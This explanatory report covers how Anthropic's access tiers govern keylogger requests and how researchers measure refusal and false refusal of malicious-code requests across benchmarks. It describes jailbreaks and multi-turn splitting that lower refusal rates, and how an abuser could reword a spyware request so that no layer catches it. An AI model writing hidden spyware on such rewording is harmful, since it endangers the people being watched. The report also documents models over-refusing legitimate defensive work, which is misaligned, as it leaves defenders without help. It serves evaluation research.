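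Anthropic introduces the six bans with the word "including", so there may be others. The full usage policy still applies, and it bans malware. Anthropic wrote its July categories for Fable 5, and the October rules neither withdraw them nor apply them to verified users.

Neither the program's rules nor the usage policy settles whether an approved red team may have the model write a keylogger for a test within an agreed scope, but the more plausible reading is that it may. That reading does not extend to stalkerware, because the exemption depends on authorisation and stalkerware by definition monitors people without their consent. A team that needs certainty would have to ask Anthropic, since an unblocked request would show only that the classifiers let it through that day. Anthropic also warns approved users that some work their tier allows may still be blocked.

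### Six requests, one piece of knowledge

The following six requests all draw on knowledge of how software records typing. The outcomes apply to Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Google set their own rules and may decide some cases differently.

| Request | Expected outcome | Settled or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how keyloggers work | An answer | Settled: education is benign |
| Check a computer for a keylogger | Help | Settled: looking for threats and analysing logs are benign |
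| Analyse a suspected keylogger | Help, perhaps with interruptions | Settled that it is allowed, but not that it will go through |
| Record keys typed into one's own visible application | Help | Inferred: no published category names it |
| Build a hidden logger for a partner's laptop | Refusal, whatever the user's tier | Settled: stalkerware is prohibited |
| Build a hidden logger for an authorised test | A block without verification; probably help with Red Team Access | Settled for unverified users of Fable 5, inferred for an approved red team |

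The first two requests should pass every layer, and a block would be an unintended side effect of the safety margin. Anyone can make them without verification, which matters because a person asking how to find a keylogger may be a victim of one.

Anthropic's July categories class analysing a sample as benign, but an early October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* warned that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and advised professionals to apply if that happened. The two are compatible if the July list describes what Anthropic intends and the warning describes what its classifiers do. An analyst who works with samples every day should probably get Defense Access. Someone who finds one strange file on their own computer is unlikely to go through an identity check to have it explained, and may need to try another model or take the file to a security company.

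A programmer who wants to record keys in their own application might be building a typing tutor or investigating why a shortcut fails. The program reads only what people type into its own window, and they can see that it is running. The usage policy does not forbid this if users know about the recording, and a well-trained model should treat it as ordinary programming. The most likely obstacle is the word "keylogger", which may trigger a classifier that "input logging" would not.

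If that programmer later wants to record typing in other programs as well, they are asking for a general keylogger. The policy would still allow this on a computer that they own and only they use. But the classifier has no information about who owns or uses the computer, so it might reasonably block the request.

The man who wants a hidden logger for his partner's laptop fails at every layer if he says so. His request breaks the usage policy, the model has been trained to refuse it, the classifier should recognise it as spyware, and no tier of verified access would permit it. If he doesn't mention his partner, a request for a hidden program that records everything and sends it away still looks like spyware. If he also leaves out the hiding and the sending, his request may look the same as the programmer's, and none of the five layers reliably catches it. He can then install the program on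 his partner's laptop himself.

The authorised tester may want the same code as the man in the previous example, so the outcome depends on evidence from outside the conversation. Without verification, Fable 5's classifiers should block the tester's request even if the tester describes the contract truthfully, because Anthropic intends them to block penetration testing as well as spyware development. Defense Access isn't enough either, because developing offensive tools requires Red Team Access. If the tester has Red Team Access, and a second approval for any client work, the published rules don't settle whether the request is allowed.

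### Do identity checks shut out independent researchers?

Independent researchers can get Defense Access, which covers much of what they do, including malware analysis and bug hunting. They can't get Red Team Access without an organisation, however good their work is. To qualify, a freelancer who tests small companies' defences would have to register a business, wait a year and find a second certified tester, or show one of the credentials that established firms use.

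Some researchers will be unwilling to apply even for the lowest tier. People who investigate spyware used by governments may have good reasons not to hand over a passport and let a company keep their conversations. Location can also count against an applicant. In the early October version of the rules, Anthropic says it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access or divert the capabilities. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These checks could keep out companies that sell spyware to governments, but they may also count against a legitimate researcher in a country with an intrusive government.

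Axios raises a broader concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Access to models has become a competitive advantage in security work, so a firm that is refused access can lose business. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

For keyloggers, the exclusion does limited damage because simple ones are easy to get. It does more harm to people whose work depends on what only the strongest models can do, such as finding complex vulnerabilities. Developers could reduce this harm by accepting public research as evidence from individuals, as Anthropic already does from in-house teams, and by letting universities or non-profits vouch for them. Dropping the checks would go too far, because the model would again have only the user's word to go on.

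### Do open-weight models make the controls pointless?

The safeguards that a provider runs, including identity checks, do not apply when people run an open-weight model themselves. A criminal who can run such a model and train away its refusals can therefore avoid nearly everything described above.

Small open-weight models could already produce programs that capture input in the *MalGEN* tests, so controls on the leading models can't keep basic keyloggers scarce. For the most advanced capabilities, controls give defenders more time. In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic described Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos, as giving defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

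When Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, it warned that systems similar to the project's model could be widely available within six to 12 months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*. Anthropic also acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model. It released Fable 5 to the public not long afterwards, with a wide safety margin as one of the precautions.

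The controls are more effective against people who would never set up their own model, such as a jealous partner who asks the assistant already on his phone. They would be less effective against him if easy-to-use apps included open-weight models with their safety training removed.

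## How refusal of malicious-code requests is measured

Researchers test refusal training by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it declines. The refusal rate is the number declined divided by the number sent, so a model that declines 150 of 200 requests has a rate of 75 percent. The rate can change by tens of percentage points depending on which requests the researchers choose, how they run the model and how they judge each answer.

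*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review from May 2026, compares thirteen public collections of malicious-code prompts from 2023 to 2025. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. The two reviewers, who also proposed the distinction between code requests and knowledge requests, did not average the refusal rates, because the prompts and the judging differ so much that they thought the average would be impossible to interpret.

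The review leaves out tests of whether a model's ordinary code contains security flaws, although people often use "code security" to mean both this and the refusal of malicious-code requests. A model could refuse every request for a keylogger and still write a banking app with serious security flaws.

### From AdvBench to MOCHA

The oldest collection in the review is AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023 to study jailbreaks. It has 520 short handwritten prompts about malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation. Models with safety training refused nearly all of them when no jailbreak was added. Other researchers later used AdvBench to test refusals of malicious code, although only about a quarter of its prompts ask for software.

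Meta released its first cybersecurity benchmark, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), in December 2023. Security engineers wrote sentence fragments, which the researchers combined into requests and reworded with a language model. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories of attack technique. The seven models tested complied with 53 percent of the requests on average, and models specialised in coding complied more often than the others.

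The 53 percent compliance rate is hard to interpret. Bhatt and colleagues set out to test "openly malicious requests", but some of their prompt fragments present the user as a researcher or security tester, or ask for a harmless example. A model that helps a self-described tester scan a network may be doing what its developer wants. Some of the compliance could therefore reflect a disagreement about policy rather than a failure of safety training.

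To build *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected 392 repositories of real malware from GitHub, had ChatGPT summarise what the programs did, checked the summaries by hand, and wrote 473 prompts. Eleven models refused an average of 28.71 percent of the prompts, and the rate varied widely with the form of the request.

| What the prompt asks for | Prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
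| A program, with the malware or attack named | 80 | 60.80% |
| A program, with only its function described | 102 | 28.43% |
| A program, with a jailbreak added | 100 | 36.18% |
| The missing part of a malicious program | 100 | 15.36% |
| A malicious program translated into another programming language | 91 | 7.29% |

The models refused 40.36 percent of the time when the prompt described the program in words and 11.52 percent when it supplied malicious code to work on. They seem to have relied heavily on alarming vocabulary, which is less common in code. The 7.29 percent refusal rate for translation is a serious failure of recognition, but it is weaker evidence of harm because a user who wants malware translated already has the malware.

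The headline average also depends on how many prompts of each kind Chen and colleagues wrote. With no change in the models' behavior, it would have been about 26 percent if the prompts had been split equally between words and code, and 40 percent if all had been in words.

Jailbreaks generally lower refusal rates. *MalwareBench*, a 2025 collection that the review describes, applies eleven jailbreak methods to each of 320 requests for malicious programs, for a total of 3,520 prompts. Across 29 models, the average refusal rate was 60.93 percent for the plain requests and 39.92 percent for the jailbroken ones. *RMCBench* is a partial exception because most of its jailbreaks had been written for ChatGPT, and six of the eleven models refused those prompts more often than plain descriptions.

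MOCHA, also from 2025, is the most relevant to keyloggers because it lists them as one of 13 kinds of malware, separately from spyware. It includes 1,821 single requests, 5,430 jailbroken ones and 3,601 conversations that spread a harmful task over several messages. Closed models had average refusal rates between 13.0 and 54.5 percent, and open-weight models between 2.5 and 49.0 percent. For one open-weight model, spreading the task over several messages lowered its refusal rate by 54.1 percentage points. The averages cover all 13 kinds of malware, not keyloggers alone.

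The review proposes a common list of 22 malware categories that would put keyloggers under spyware. A shared list would make tests easier to compare, but this grouping would hide a useful distinction. Almost everyone agrees that a model should refuse to write spyware, while many developers would allow a visible keylogger for a study with consenting volunteers. A test that counts both as spyware would penalise a model for helping with such a study.

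All these scores are out of date. The models in *RMCBench* date from 2022 to 2024, and the best of them, Llama-2-13B, refused 48.84 percent of prompts. MOCHA also showed that training models on about 10,000 of its prompts raised their refusal rates on other tests by up to 32.4 percent. That training set is not in the public release, but developers can train models on most of the other collections. A high score on an old public test may therefore partly reflect training on similar prompts.

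### Does the test ask for code or for knowledge?

Most AdvBench prompts are requests for information, while all *RMCBench* prompts are requests for code. If a model refuses one kind more often than the other, its score will depend on the proportion of each in the benchmark. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful knowledge requests but only 40 percent of code requests. The table applies these hypothetical rates to the mix of requests in three real collections.

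| Collection | Code requests | Knowledge requests | The hypothetical model's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 123 | 393 | 82% |
| CySecBench (a sample) | 702 | 1,118 | 74% |
| *RMCBench* | 473 | 0 | 40% |

Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that three different models had taken the tests.

The counts in the table come from Young and Moody, who had five models label 6,675 prompts from eight collections. They gave each model the same definitions and eight worked examples, and told it to answer only "CODE" or "KNOWLEDGE". A label needed at least three of the five votes. This produced 4,748 code requests and 1,923 knowledge requests. The other four prompts asked for a game or app that promoted something harmful, and the votes split evenly on whether that meant finished software or a design for it.

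All the models agreed on 76.9 percent of the prompts, and at least four agreed on 95.0 percent. Young and Moody had sorted 3,133 of these prompts with five other models in an earlier paper, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. The two panels gave the same label to 94.45 percent of the 3,133. Most of the differences came from 98 prompts that, according to the later paper, the first panel had left undecided, although the earlier paper reported no undecided prompts.

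Young and Moody conclude that the distinction is real and stable, not a product of the particular models they used. But both panels used the same instructions, and no humans labelled the prompts for comparison. Agreement about what a prompt asks for also doesn't show that models refuse the two kinds of request at different rates.

Some requests labeled "code" should not be refused. The 4,748 code requests include 971 from Scam2Prompt, a collection of ordinary-looking requests from software developers. These requests were chosen because several models had responded with code containing the addresses of scam websites. The right response is to write the program without the scam address. Another 1,993 come from ASTRA, whose prompts present malicious tasks as security tests, compliance audits or research. Together these two collections supply 62 percent of the code requests, so a refusal rate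 for the whole set would be a poor measure of how often models refuse blunt requests for a keylogger.

#### The unpublished comparison

The review cites another study by the same two researchers. It reports that thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for knowledge but a much smaller share of matching requests for code. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. The sentence reporting this is ambiguous, and because the study is unpublished, nobody outside the project can check how well the requests matched.

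If the finding holds, coding models are most permissive where a single answer can do the most damage. But that would be surprising for keyloggers, because explanations of how they work are ordinary educational material, which models should provide more readily than the program itself. The gap may be due to the topics of the requests. In the earlier prompt bank, the 388 knowledge requests kept for comparison all came from AdvBench, which covers fraud and weapons as well as malware. A model could refuse to explain how to build a bomb but agree to write a port scanner because bombs are more dangerous, not because one request is for text and the other for code.

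A fairer test would pair requests on the same topic, such as a request to explain how a keylogger hides and a request to write one that hides. It would also need pairs from many topics, because the result for keyloggers might not hold for ransomware.

### What happens between the prompt and the answer

After preparing the prompts, researchers have to set a maximum length for the model's answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a general test of harmful requests, found that changing this maximum could change a jailbreak's measured success by up to 30 percent. Many earlier studies had looked for refusals by searching answers for stock phrases, and had not used a common length. *HarmBench* fixed the maximum at 512 tokens (word fragments), which would cut off all but fairly short programs. *RMCBench* allowed 4,096 tokens.

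Refusal rates also depend on how much randomness the model uses when it picks each token. *HarmBench* used none, so each prompt always produced the same answer. With some randomness, as in *RMCBench*, a model may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. If a model refused a certain request 85 percent of the time and each attempt was independent, someone who asked five times would have a 56 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are probably not fully independent, because some requests are much easier to recognise as harmful than others. Still, a refusal rate based on one attempt per prompt overstates how well refusals stop a persistent user.

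The measured refusal rate also depends on how prompts reach the model. The host's filter that kept some of Young and Moody's prompts from reaching gpt-oss-120b blocked 115 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, or 22.1 percent. A researcher who ran AdvBench through the same host and counted every block as a refusal would have recorded 115 refusals of prompts the model never received.

Refusal rates for a bare model and a finished product can differ and both be correct, because the product may have safeguards beyond the model's training. The product's rate is more relevant to the risk of misuse by a jealous partner using an ordinary assistant. Testing the bare model shows how much its training contributes and what protection would remain if the other safeguards failed.

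### When does an answer count as compliance?

Many answers to malicious-code requests neither refuse nor comply. A model may misunderstand the request, produce gibberish, or give general advice without writing a program. In a hypothetical test of 100 requests for a keylogger, a model might produce 40 refusals, 10 irrelevant answers, 15 sets of written instructions, 20 programs with errors and 15 programs that run. Researchers differ in how they treat the answers that fall between refusal and compliance.

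| What counts as compliance | Answers that count | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except a refusal | 60 | 60% |
| Relevant help, including written instructions | 50 | 50% |
| A recognisable program, even with errors | 35 | 35% |
| A program that runs | 15 | 15% |

The refusal rate is 40 percent in every row, so a compliance rate of 15 percent does not mean that the model refused the other 85 percent of requests.

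In *RMCBench*, Chen and colleagues count relevant help as a failure, whether it is malware or written guidance on how to build it. They count an answer as a refusal if the model declines the harmful part but offers something safe instead. Irrelevant and garbled answers go into a third category, so the refusal and compliance rates don't quite add up to 100 percent.

In *HarmBench*, a test case can succeed even if the model performs the requested behaviour badly. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a keylogger with incorrect code. This rule is sensible for measuring safeguards because a model that tries to write a keylogger and makes a mistake has still failed to refuse. A stricter rule would make models that code badly look safe, and their compliance rates would rise as their coding improved, even if they were no more willing to help.

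Counting only programs that run is better for estimating what a user would gain from the answer, and therefore the immediate harm. JAWS-Bench, the test of coding agents, used several of these standards and found that agents starting with an empty folder complied more than twice as often as they produced harmful programs that ran. The compliance rate is more useful to a developer deciding whether to retrain a model.

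None of these standards covers whether the answer adds anything to what a search engine would find. When Mazeika and colleagues chose their 510 harmful behaviours, they made sure that a significant portion would be hard to accomplish with a search engine. They didn't require this of every behaviour, because developers may want a model to refuse things that are also available elsewhere. A request for a basic keylogger tests whether a model follows such a policy, but it is a poor test of uplift.

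### How accurate are the judges?

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most researchers have a language model judge them and can then check a sample by hand. In Bhatt and colleagues' check, 94 percent of the answers that the judge marked as helpful to an attacker were helpful, but the judge found only 84 percent of the helpful answers. If those figures hold across the whole test, the judge missed more helpful answers than it wrongly marked as helpful, so the true average compliance rate was about 59 percent instead of 53.

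In *RMCBench*, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with their own on 269 answers. GPT-4 identified all 60 refusals and wrongly marked five other answers as refusals. It did much worse with irrelevant or garbled answers, marking 27 of 38 as compliance. In this sample, it therefore overstated the refusal rate by only two percentage points, but the compliance rate by nine. Chen and colleagues report a weighted accuracy of 96.2 percent, although the unweighted share of matching verdicts is 88 percent. They were right to use the refusal rate as the main result, since GPT-4 was better at recognising refusals.

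Results can depend as much on the judge as on the model being tested. *MalwareBench* compared three possible judges with expert labels on 300 answers. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80 percent of the time, Llama-3.3-70B about 69 percent, and GPT-4o-mini about 67 percent. The judges also had to grade the quality of the malicious code on a four-level scale, which is harder than spotting a refusal.

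A judge can also fail on unusual answers. Mazeika and colleagues tested several judges on answers that began with a refusal but then fulfilled the request, on random harmless paragraphs, and on harmful answers to a different request. Many judges from earlier studies handled these badly. A method that looks only for an apology would count an answer as a refusal even if the answer went on to provide a keylogger.

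Human raters are also an imperfect standard. The review warns that in a study by Movva and colleagues, GPT-4's safety ratings of conversations had a correlation of only 0.59 with human ratings. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* cites the same study but adds that the median human rater reached 0.51. GPT-4's low figure may therefore be due more to the difficulty of rating conversations than to the use of a model.

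### Kappa, and why it can collapse

When several judges label the same answers, researchers want to know whether they agree more often than they would by luck. Two judges who both say "refusal" 90 percent of the time will agree often even if neither reads the answers. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, the share of items on which the judges gave the same label. P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is used for two judges and Fleiss' kappa for larger panels.

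Suppose two judges sort 100 prompts into code and knowledge, each uses both labels equally often, and they agree on 98 prompts. If their labels were independent, the chance that both say "code" would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance that both say "knowledge" would be the same, so P<sub>e</sub> is 0.5. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96, which is excellent agreement.

Now suppose that nearly all the prompts ask for code. Each judge labels 99 as code and one as knowledge, but they pick different prompts as the exception, so they still agree on 98 of 100. P<sub>e</sub> is now 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about −0.01. The observed agreement hasn't changed, but kappa has fallen from nearly perfect to slightly worse than chance.

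Young and Moody had this problem in four of their eight collections. They calculated observed agreement as the share of pairs among the five judges that gave the same label, so a four-to-one vote counts as 0.6.

| Collection | Share labelled code | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 24% | 0.963 | 0.910 |
| CySecBench (a sample) | 39% | 0.839 | 0.664 |
| RedCode-Gen | 100% | 0.850 | −0.081 |
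| *MalwareBench* (plain requests) | 100% | 0.989 | −0.006 |

The judges agreed about equally often on CySecBench and RedCode-Gen, but their kappa scores make it look as if they did well on one and failed completely on the other. When more than 95 percent of a collection has the same label, Young and Moody recommend reporting observed agreement and marking kappa as uninformative.

That avoids a misleading number, but high observed agreement on a lopsided collection is weak evidence too. In the example with 99 code prompts, the judges never agreed that a prompt was a knowledge request, and a judge that always answered "code" would have done just as well. The low kappa correctly reflects that such a collection can't show whether the judges can tell the two labels apart. Testing that requires a set with many prompts of both kinds, ideally labeled by people, and researchers should report how often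 the judges label each kind correctly.

The same problem would affect the labels that matter most for a refusal rate, those recording whether each answer was a refusal. None of the thirteen collections in the review reports kappa or a similar statistic for these labels, and the review recommends that future ones do. A model that refuses everything, or almost nothing, would produce lopsided labels, and kappa would again be very low even if the judges mostly agreed. Kappa would also miss any error that all the judges share, such as five models all mistaking a polite evasion for a refusal.

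### Recent models

Newer models can score far higher than those in *RMCBench*, but the scores still depend on the test. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) evaluated eight models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. One part of the study measured refusal and utility (how much useful work the agent did) on a single attempt.

| Model | Refusal rate | Utility |
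|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 0% |

Google's two models differ by 57 percentage points, so knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to how it behaves. The more capable Gemini model was also the more permissive.

Another part of the study recorded whether agents noticed that they were working in a production environment (a system in live use). In that part, six models refused at most 5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate fell from 85 percent to zero, and GPT-5.2's fell from 100 to 62 percent. Opus 4.5's earlier rate of 85 percent is close to what Anthropic found when it tested four recent Claude models on requests that broke its policy, but such a match between different tests proves little, since the same model refused nothing in this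 part of the study.

The study used cybersecurity tasks for agents rather than requests for keyloggers, and the companies have since released newer models. The results still show that not all models have learned to refuse, since Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 13 percent of tasks in the stricter part of the study. They also show that a model can refuse nearly everything in one setting and be less cautious in another.

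Research on biology prompts has found similar swings in refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent five models the same requests in five framings. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6 percent in the original framing and 86.7 percent in another, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed between 94.4 and 100 percent. Nova Pro would rank near the bottom under one framing and slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6's usual score under another. The size of the effect may not carry over to malware requests, but it would be rash to assume that coding tests are unaffected.

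### What can a single refusal rate show?

A refusal rate is most useful for comparing models, or versions of one model, under identical conditions. If a developer retrains a model and its refusal rate on the same prompts rises from 60 to 80 percent, with the same judge and settings, the retraining has probably changed how the model responds to requests of that kind. The comparison remains useful despite many flaws in the test because a judge that is slightly too lenient, for example, will usually be lenient with both versions.

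A very low refusal rate is also informative without a comparison. If a model complies with most of a set of plainly malicious requests, its safety training has failed on those requests, however it responds to others.

High refusal rates are harder to interpret, because a model that refuses all 80 *RMCBench* prompts that name the malware might still fail on other requests of the same kind. Even if the 80 were a random sample of such requests, a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3.7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Repeating each prompt doesn't solve this. The 180 answers behind each rate in *RefusalBench* come from 36 prompts, each tried five times, and five answers to one prompt give less evidence about how a model will respond to new prompts than answers to five different ones.

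An average refusal rate across many kinds of malware can also hide how a model handles keylogger requests. If a tenth of a test's prompts concern keyloggers, two models could both refuse 90 percent of the prompts even though one refuses every keylogger request and the other refuses none. CIRCLE, another collection in the review, tests requests for programs that use up a computer's memory, processor time or disk space. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1 percent of these requests and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5 percent, but these rates are almost no evidence of how either model would respond to someone who wanted a keylogger to spy on a partner.

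For keyloggers, a useful report would give separate refusal rates for requests for explanations, for programs that only record keystrokes, and for hidden programs that also send the data elsewhere. Readers can't tell from a single combined rate whether the model distinguished sensibly among these requests. The report would also state whether the safeguards around the model were switched on and how many of the generated programs worked.

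A model can achieve a perfect refusal rate without understanding the request. In the cybersecurity study, GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 100 percent by giving the same one-sentence apology every time, and its utility was zero.

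## How refusal of legitimate security work is measured

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful prompts, so researchers also need to measure the false refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests in a test that a model declines. If a model declines 12 of 100 requests from people who want to detect or remove keyloggers, its false refusal rate is 12 percent.

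Researchers measuring these refusals have to decide which requests are legitimate. An analyst cleaning an infected laptop might ask how a keylogger survives a restart, but so might someone planning to infect one. Researchers either write prompts they consider harmless or collect prompts from people they know to be defenders.

### CyberSecEval 2 and borderline prompts

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, proposed the false refusal rate as a measure for cybersecurity. Training a model to reject unsafe prompts can also make it reject harmless ones, which they called the safety-utility tradeoff. For a given risk, the rate is the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for prompts carrying that risk. In practice, testers have to guess why a model refused, because they see only the refusal.

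The "borderline" prompts written to cover the risk of helping with cyberattacks look malicious but are harmless and show no bad intent. One example of an ambiguous request is port scanning, which means checking which services on a network accept connections. The request is ambiguous because it could come from an administrator scanning their own network or an intruder scanning someone else's.

In March and April 2024, the researchers ran these prompts on models from Meta, OpenAI and Google, and plotted each model's false refusals against its refusals of attack requests. Several models refused less than 15 percent of the harmless borderline prompts, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70 percent. It had looked successful when tested only on harmful prompts, because it refused far more of them than its predecessors did and came close to the best models.

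Average compliance with the malicious prompts fell from 52 percent in the first edition of the test to 28 percent, but some of the fall may have come from models refusing anything that mentioned hacking. Bhatt and colleagues nevertheless judged the tradeoff between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones to be small for many models.

A borderline prompt doesn't show whether its sender is a legitimate user or a careful attacker. Researchers who call a refusal "false" are therefore judging that a model should help everyone who sends that prompt.

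According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, MOCHA, a later collection of malicious prompts, was paired with two sets of ordinary programming exercises. Because the exercises don't involve security, they could detect a general decline in a model's coding ability but not a refusal to analyse a keylogger.

### Requests from a cyber defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI used real requests from 2,390 conversations in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all released in 2024.

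The overall refusal rate was 12.2 percent. Claude refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. The rate was highest for system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), at 43.8 percent, followed by malware analysis at 34.3 percent. No model refused a request to analyse logs.

These rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues used software that counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about a suspicious file could easily contain either, so the figure for malware analysis may be among the most inflated. In a check of 200 answers, the software marked 50 percent as refusals, while three human labellers marked 35 percent. The software marked only 12.2 percent of the full set, so the 200 answers can't have been typical. The check therefore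 shows that the software overcounts refusals, but not by how much across the full set.

The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of prompts that did not. But such terms predicted individual refusals poorly. A predictor that used only the alarming terms and claims of authority scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827. An analyst who avoids the word "keylogger" may therefore still get a refusal.

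Surprisingly, the refusal rate was higher when students mentioned that they were authorised defenders or taking part in a competition (21.8 percent) than when they didn't (11.6 percent). When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to remove these statements, the rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, because answers vary between attempts and the researchers do not report resending the prompts unchanged. They also report a 50 percent refusal rate for prompts with both a claim of authority and an alarming term, but their published rates imply that only about ten conversations had both.

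Campbell and colleagues consider this a failure, since authorisation separates a defender from an intruder. But a model can't verify a claim of authorisation, and people attempting jailbreaks often make the same claim. Ignoring the claim is therefore reasonable, but refusing because of it makes sense only if attackers make it more often than defenders do. A competition in which every defender was genuine can't show whether they do.

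### Anthropic's paired test of Claude Code

Tests of agents rarely measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of legitimate ones. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* argues that existing benchmarks mainly measure how well agents carry out offensive tasks and neglect the question of when agents should refuse. Anthropic's test of Claude Code is an exception, because it pairs requests the agent should refuse with requests it should fulfil.

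Anthropic's evaluation uses 61 malicious prompts and 61 sensitive but permitted ones. The malicious prompts break Anthropic's usage policy and include requests to create malware and to develop software that monitors people without their consent. The permitted prompts include requests to run network reconnaissance tools, test a website for vulnerabilities and analyse the output of a penetration test. Anthropic runs each prompt ten times, or 1,220 runs per model, without the extra safeguards it may add to its products. It measures how often the model refuses the malicious prompts and how often it succeeds at the permitted ones.

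Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, which describe its tests of each new model. The table uses the system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026).

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% | June |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.21% | 89.16% | June |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% | June |
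| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | Both |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | Both |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | July |

Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but its success rate on permitted requests was almost six percentage points lower. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 refuses dual-use and benign requests more often. Mythos 5's results suggest that a model can refuse malicious requests reliably without losing as much on permitted ones, since it refused only about two percentage points fewer malicious requests than Sonnet 5 and completed eight points more of the permitted ones. With 61 prompts in each half, however, five prompts that fail every time could produce an eight-point gap.

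The two rows for Opus 4.8 show why comparing scores from different cards is risky. In less than a month, its refusal rate fell by almost six points and its success rate rose by five. Anthropic attributes such differences to updates to the evaluation, yet the scores for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 stayed the same to two decimal places. Either the updates affected only some models, or Anthropic carried over the older scores. If it carried them over, comparing Sonnet 5 with Opus 5 would be unfair.

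Mythos Preview's scores have also changed. *Claude Code*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's earlier results, reports a refusal rate of 96.72 percent and a success rate of 92.75 percent for Mythos Preview. The corresponding rates for Sonnet 4.6 are 80.94 and 97.47 percent, but that model was tested with a reminder about file tools that Mythos Preview did not get. In Anthropic's June figures, both rates are lower for both models.

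In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests at rates comparable to those of recent Claude models and continued to help with dual-use and benign security tasks.

### How rare attackers change the result

The practical meaning of a success rate above 90 percent depends on what share of requests are malicious. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 security requests and 0.5 percent of them are malicious. That percentage is invented, because nobody has published the real one. There would be 5,000 malicious requests and 995,000 legitimate ones.

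With the earlier scores for Mythos Preview, the model would refuse 96.72 percent of the malicious requests, or 4,836. It would also fail on 7.25 percent of the legitimate ones, or about 72,000. That makes roughly 15 failed legitimate requests for each malicious request stopped. In general:

failures per malicious request refused = (1 − p)(1 − s) / (p × r)

Here p is the share of requests that are malicious, r is the refusal rate on malicious requests, and s is the success rate on legitimate ones. The table applies the formula to several models with p at 0.5 percent.

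| Model and scores | Malicious requests refused | Malicious requests not refused | Legitimate requests failed | Failures per malicious request refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier scores | 4,836 | 164 | 72,100 | 15 |
| Mythos Preview, June scores | 4,810 | 190 | 107,900 | 22 |
| Sonnet 4.6, June scores | 3,830 | 1,170 | 26,600 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5, June scores | 4,618 | 382 | 84,100 | 18 |
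| Opus 5, July scores | 4,450 | 550 | 1,800 | 0.4 |

Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 would stop almost 800 more malicious requests and cause about 57,500 more legitimate ones to fail, or 73 for each additional malicious request stopped.

The ratio depends heavily on the invented percentage of malicious requests. With the earlier Mythos Preview scores, it would be about 1.4 at 5 percent and about 150 at 0.05 percent. The real traffic for Mythos Preview probably included unusually few malicious requests, because Anthropic released it only to trusted defenders, according to *Section 3*, another secondary summary.

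The example also groups all failures together, although some may not be refusals. An agent can agree to test a website and then do it badly. Anthropic doesn't publish how many failures were of each kind.

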